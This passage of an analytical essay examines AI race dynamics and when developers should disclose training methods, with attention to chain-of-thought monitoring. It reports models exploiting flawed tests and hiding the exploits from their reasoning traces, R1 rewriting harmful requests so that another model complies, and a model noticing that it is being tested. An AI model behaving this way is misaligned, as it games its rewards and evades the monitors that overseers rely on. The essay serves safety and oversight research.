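*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased a participant's own risk of a setback at the end. In planned tests, neither a higher maximum risk nor a participant's general attitude to risk had a significant effect on these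 choices.

Among the other patterns in the choices of 338 participants, imitation was the clearest. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Participants who had just played safe also tended to take more risks when they were behind, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect seems to have been slightly reversed among participants who had just taken a risk. The study's title puts this weaker finding first. If companies behave like these participants, a company's paper showing that it cut corners could do more damage than one showing that it is ahead.

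### Does openness still tighten a race that is already level?

In 2017, Bostrom argued that openness about algorithms and code brings competitors closer together. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the front. A leader then loses the time to pause and the option of using a safety measure that makes its system worse. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it without falling behind. Bostrom added that a large enough group of competitors will probably include one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

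If two companies are truly level, neither can pause alone without falling behind the other, whether or not one of them publishes. But if their scores are equal even though one has a better method, publishing that method can still remove a real lead.

The two leaders may also share a lead over everyone else. In the earlier example of closed parity, the funded follower needed six months to catch up on its own and three with a recipe. If the leaders agreed to stop for safety work, they could pause for six months before the follower caught up, but for only three if one of them had published. If the rival had already published its own method, a second recipe would shorten the pause by at most a month, from three to two. Bostrom's argument therefore still applies at parity, but mainly to the leaders' distance from the rest, and it is much weaker once a good recipe is public.

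*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, gives another reason to care how far behind a follower is. In the model, when competitors are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If AI companies behave similarly, helping a follower catch up could lead it to take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

Bostrom allowed an exception for the case where very advanced AI is still far off. A method published today may have spread everywhere anyway by the time a pause matters, so publishing it does little harm. The assumption that very advanced AI is far off was easier to believe in 2017 than it is now.

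### Can level competitors slow down together?

A joint pause has become less hypothetical. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour one if every competitor took part. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research can catch up, and the heads of several other American companies expressed support.

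Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking companies would keep development in pace with safety research without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research, and constant racing is no longer stable. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

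In one numerical example, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1 per unit of time. At 0.9, each company would be better off if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down if the other always races. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the real risk.

When the two companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model cooperate, the leader sometimes waits for the follower to catch up, and then they proceed together. Parity is then part of a stable arrangement, whereas in Bostrom's account it makes restraint impossible. One reason for the difference is that the model has no third developer who could overtake the two companies while they wait.

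Cooperation becomes harder if a company can hide its newest models, because it can then build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Publishing an old training method does little to help, since it doesn't reveal what the company is training now. Regular reports on unreleased models would help more, and they wouldn't need to include training methods. However, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that when a decision to stop is permanent, faster detection can tempt each company to wait until the other has stopped. If the companies trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can make an early stop harder to achieve before it eventually makes it easier.

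### What changes if everyone expects publication?

If the leading companies followed a known rule of publishing their discoveries once a rival catches up, they would behave differently even before parity.

Disclosure at parity might reduce what a leader gains from making discoveries. Bostrom discusses the worry that companies spend less on research if they can't keep the results to themselves. He also lists reasons they would still spend, such as needing their own research to make use of other people's and attracting good researchers, who like employers that let them publish. He found the economic research on the overall effect inconclusive. Publication at parity should have a smaller effect than immediate publication, because the leader keeps its whole lead over its closest rival. In the example above, it would lose only the three months in which it would otherwise have had one competitor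 instead of two.

A smaller reward for discoveries could even improve safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories in a period of very rapid AI progress, which lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without such a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added. This contradicts Bostrom's expectation that openness intensifies the race, though both are purely theoretical. Publishing at parity would have only part of this effect, because a discovery would still give its owner a temporary lead.

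A developer that is behind might wait for the leader to publish its method instead of searching for it. Suppose it would need six months to find the method alone but expects another rival to match the leader in two. If it then needed three months to absorb the published method, it would have the capability in month five and save the cost of its own search. But the leader publishes only after a rival catches up, so if every rival waits for another to do so, parity comes later and the leader keeps its secret for longer. Disclosure at parity could therefore slow the field down.

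The idea that rivals would wait for a leader to publish is conjecture. None of the companies whose record is described above had promised in advance to publish at parity, so their rivals had no promised publication to wait for. Z.ai spent most of its research computing on work other than final training runs and shows no obvious sign of having waited for others.

Rivals might also share in return. Bostrom thought that developers would have less reason to put speed before safety if they expected to benefit from a competitor's success. But he pointed out that a policy of openness isn't a credible commitment if the developer can reverse it later. *The IAEA Solution* models a firmer bargain, in which a leader shares some discoveries and a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works partly this way, offering peaceful nuclear technology to states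 that give up nuclear weapons. A method the rival has already matched has little value in such a bargain unless it contains insights the rival still lacks.

There is mixed evidence on whether developers respond to disclosure by sharing their own work. *DAPO* released code and data in response to DeepSeek's openness, but OpenAI, which had the most to share, kept its training method secret.

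## What does late publication add for safety research, and would a narrower disclosure do?

The usual reason for publishing an old training method is to help safety research. The symmetry objection is that whatever makes a late disclosure harmless may also make it useless, because safety researchers can study the similar method a rival has already published. In the earlier example, the first developer's recipe saved the university group 12 months in closed parity, but at most one month after the rival had published. If that group works on safety, the benefit of publishing that recipe has shrunk as much as the harm.

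The objection is strong for general questions, such as whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to cheat on tests, because researchers can study those with any good reasoning model whose training method is known. It is much weaker for questions about one particular model. A competitor wants a method that works, and DeepSeek's may be as useful to it as OpenAI's. But someone who wants to know whether to trust the reasoning traces of an OpenAI model needs to know how OpenAI trained it, and DeepSeek's paper doesn't contain that information.

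The benefit to safety research can outlast the harm from publishing if the secretive developer's models have far more users than the rival's, if the developer trained them differently, or if its method affects safety in a way the open method does not.

### What researchers learned from open reasoning models

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that OpenAI's secrecy about o1's traces and training had kept outsiders from closely studying how such models reason. They could read every R1 trace, and they found that each mathematics problem had a best length of reasoning, beyond which accuracy fell, and that R1 often went back over ideas it had already examined. When a prompt contained a false statement, R1 typically noted in its trace that the statement conflicted with what it had learned, then followed the user anyway. This is mildly encouraging for anyone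 who hopes to supervise a model by reading its traces.

The team also sent R1 and three other models 200 harmful requests and used another AI model to assess the replies. It rated 30 per cent of R1's replies harmful, compared with 18 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. For requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the figures were 46.4 and 3.6 per cent. R1 was also good at rewriting harmful requests so that other models would comply. When Google's small Gemma model was given R1's rewrites, its share of harmful replies rose from 0.5 to 73 per cent.

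R1 may be less safe than V3 because it had less safety training, rather than because it was trained to reason. The published recipe shows that DeepSeek built R1 from the raw base model instead of the finished chat model, and Marjanović and colleagues note that R1 had not had much safety training. A reader with only the two models' scores could not have known that R1 was built this way.

Much of this research needed R1's traces or weights more than its training method. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), for example, examines two of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Steering vectors are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal numbers to change its behaviour, which requires access to the weights.

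Other research was possible only inside a closed company. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes a test during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. An older model, GPT-4o, read the new model's reasoning traces and caught it exploiting flaws in programming tasks. This monitor did much better than one that saw only the new model's actions and outputs.

Some direct evidence also suggests that R1 is an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI's models. When OpenAI released gpt-oss with visible reasoning traces, Marjanović and colleagues reran some of their tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did, but gpt-oss reasoned very differently. All three did best when they reasoned at moderate length, so some findings carry over. The comparison was preliminary and covered only mathematics. But OpenAI has said that it trained gpt-oss with techniques similar to those behind o3, so conclusions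 drawn from R1 may not hold for the closed models that far more people used.

### Why training details matter for oversight

The position paper that Pachocki signed in 2025 explains how training can affect what a trace reveals. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended further work on monitors, automated systems that read a model's traces and flag signs of misbehaviour. They gave two reasons why this can work. A model has to write down intermediate steps on a hard enough task, and it often writes them down even when it doesn't have to. Training could undermine both:

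- If only the final answer earns a reward, nothing keeps the trace readable, and a great deal of reinforcement learning may make it drift away from ordinary language.
- If the trace itself earns a reward, for instance for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to leave things out of it.
- Rewards for the answer can still shape the trace, because largely the same weights produce both.
- A new architecture may let the model do more of its reasoning without writing anything.

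Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build tests of monitorability, to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not ask developers to publish training recipes, and they made no recommendation about showing reasoning traces to users, because a company that shows them may feel pressure to train the traces to look safe.

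OpenAI responded to the first request with *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and reported results from such tests for Astra. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the hint changed the answer.

Outsiders can learn from scores like these that monitoring has become less reliable, but not why. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model's control over its traces had grown during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with earlier models, and that the company was still investigating why. Other developers would need to know the cause to avoid the same result.

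Published recipes have helped outsiders look for causes. Safety researchers compared the recipes of six families of open-weight models to see what pressure each developer had put on the models' reasoning traces. DeepSeek's reward model for harmlessness read R1's traces as well as its answers, while its reward model for helpfulness read only the answers. MiniMax trained the traces of its M1 model heavily against a reward model, which turned out to favour long traces. Alibaba removed traces that showed guesswork from the examples that Qwen3 imitated. But several developers did not make clear whether their reward models read the traces at all, so even a published recipe can omit the fact a safety researcher most wants. The comparison also relied only on documents, and the researchers left measuring the effects of these practices to later experiments.

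One such experiment tested a setting that looks harmless, GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Researchers trained open models on very hard programming problems with flawed tests, and told the models not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to exploit them with or without the penalty, but with it they were consistently more likely to leave the exploit out of their traces. Applying the penalty only to the answer, not the trace, roughly halved the problem.

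The experiment used a few known flaws and fairly small models, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether those companies use such a penalty. The experiment still counts against disclosing only the details that a developer thinks are relevant to safety, because few developers would have included the penalty before it was run.

Details of an old model can also stay relevant after its developer retires it. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* warns that the new models could inherit traces that are hard to monitor. A late account of one model's training might then explain a problem in a model two generations later.

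### What could a developer disclose instead?

A developer could publish a general principle without the settings needed to apply it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, November 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings this way: base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without a written trace, "some architectural changes" have the same effect, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its traces. Outside teams can test each claim on open models. The summary doesn't name the architectural changes, however, so outsiders can't use it to determine how much looping contributed to Astra's abilities. Even this summary may interest competitors, since a change that lets a model reason without writing may also make it cheaper to run.

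A second option is to disclose only facts that bear directly on safety, such as whether any reward depended on the traces. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant direct pressure of this kind on the model. A rival learns almost nothing about how to train a better model from that sentence. A developer can therefore publish such facts when it releases the model, while people are deciding whether to rely on it, instead of waiting for rivals to catch up.

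Confidential reports to a regulator can contain more. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, commits its signatories to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report includes a high-level description of the architecture, the training method and the data. It should also cover anything that materially changes the risks, such as new architectures that greatly improve capabilities or traces that people find harder to read. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, and can ask for a detailed description of the architecture.

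OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to TNW. Under the timetable in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying rules for new models since August 2026. If OpenAI has kept to the code, European officials should already have a description of the architecture that the public learned about from a leak.

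Such a report gives rivals little unless it leaks. EU law requires people who receive a model's documentation to protect its trade secrets, as the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) notes. But confidentiality prevents outside scientists from checking the report or building on it. The code's signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

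The safety chapter also includes a limited form of the parity argument. A developer is exempt from the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Being less capable than a rival's closed model does not qualify, and an exempt developer must still report.

Finally, a developer can let an independent evaluator see confidential material and publish conclusions about it. OpenAI came close to this after it discovered that the AI graders that set the rewards had been able to read the traces in some training runs for released models. It investigated, concluded that the damage was probably small, and showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8 per cent of the training episodes for three of its models.

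Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The graders' scores hardly changed when the graders could see the traces, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed about level during the affected training. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have added. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

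The reviewer still lacked one important number, the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts. If it had penalised only the one trace in a thousand that mentioned a wish for power, about 15 attempts in a million would have taught the model not to mention such wishes. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Whether 15 in a million is enough to change the model depends on the total number of attempts. A rough figure given in confidence would have let the reviewer judge this without the training recipe.

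Evaluators also need enough time and access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its traces on two of them, according to the system card. Apollo had no access to the traces of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model for some comparisons. It found low rates of misbehaviour but did not consider them substantial evidence either way, partly because the test was so short and partly because Astra often remarked that it was being tested.

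The EU code would improve on this in some respects. After release, independent evaluators should get free access to the most capable version of the model, its traces, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But this access doesn't include training details, so evaluators could see that a trace omits something without learning what in training caused the omission.

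### Can a narrow disclosure mislead?

A company that chooses which facts to release can give a false impression without saying anything false. Pachocki's statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's reassured many readers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now and could easily turn up. The exchange appears in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*. Greenblatt wanted to know whether OpenAI could run the model with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would then perform better. OpenAI could answer both questions without explaining how it trained the model.

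Statements about rewards have the same weakness. A developer could truthfully write that it never graded traces even if it had trained the model to imitate traces that people had tidied up, or had used a penalty like the one in GRPO.

An honest developer can also be wrong about its own training. OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning traces and found the breaches only after building an automated system to look for them. Before the breaches became known, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed.

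The value of a narrow statement depends on how much readers trust the company. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's account of the accidental grading very reasonable if any missing facts were favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI had selected the evidence to persuade.

A full recipe would give a company less room to choose what it discloses, but the company could still leave things out, as DeepSeek did with its data. An easier remedy is to agree on the questions in advance. If every developer had to state which graders saw the traces, in what share of training, and how it had checked, a missing answer would be easy to notice.

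### Which parts of a recipe help whom?

Some safety research does need most of a recipe. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training a model explicitly to write informative traces made it easier to monitor, even when its monitorability had already declined. The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would last through continued training. Outsiders can test this with open recipes, but they can't tell whether the gains would persist under OpenAI's training unless they know roughly what it involves.

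Most of the questions above could be answered with much less than a full recipe. The table divides a recipe for a reasoning model into parts and estimates how useful each would be to different readers. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and they assume closed parity, meaning that no equivalent recipe is public. If the rival has published one, most of the ratings for rivals and weaker actors fall. Ratings for safety researchers fall less where the information concerns one developer's own models.

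| Part of the recipe | Use to a rival at parity | Use to weaker actors | Use to safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle, such as rewarding answers that a program can check | Low: its own method already works | Moderate: shows where to spend effort | Moderate: suggests what to test on open models |
| Algorithm | Low to moderate: may improve on its own | Moderate: saves a search, but still needs tuning | Moderate: shows which rewards and penalties affect the traces |
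| Settings | Moderate to high: may raise the limit of its method | High for teams with enough chips, otherwise low | Low for most settings, high for the few that shape traces |
| Data | Moderate: adds to its own collection | High: problems with reliable answers are hard to assemble | High if it shows which traces the model imitated |
| Failed attempts | Low for old ones, high for recent ones | Moderate to high: saves wasted training runs | Moderate, but high if the failure made a model less safe |
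| Safety findings, such as whether graders read the traces | Low, unless they hint at a new capability | Low, though useful to those who want to train safely | High, especially at the model's release |
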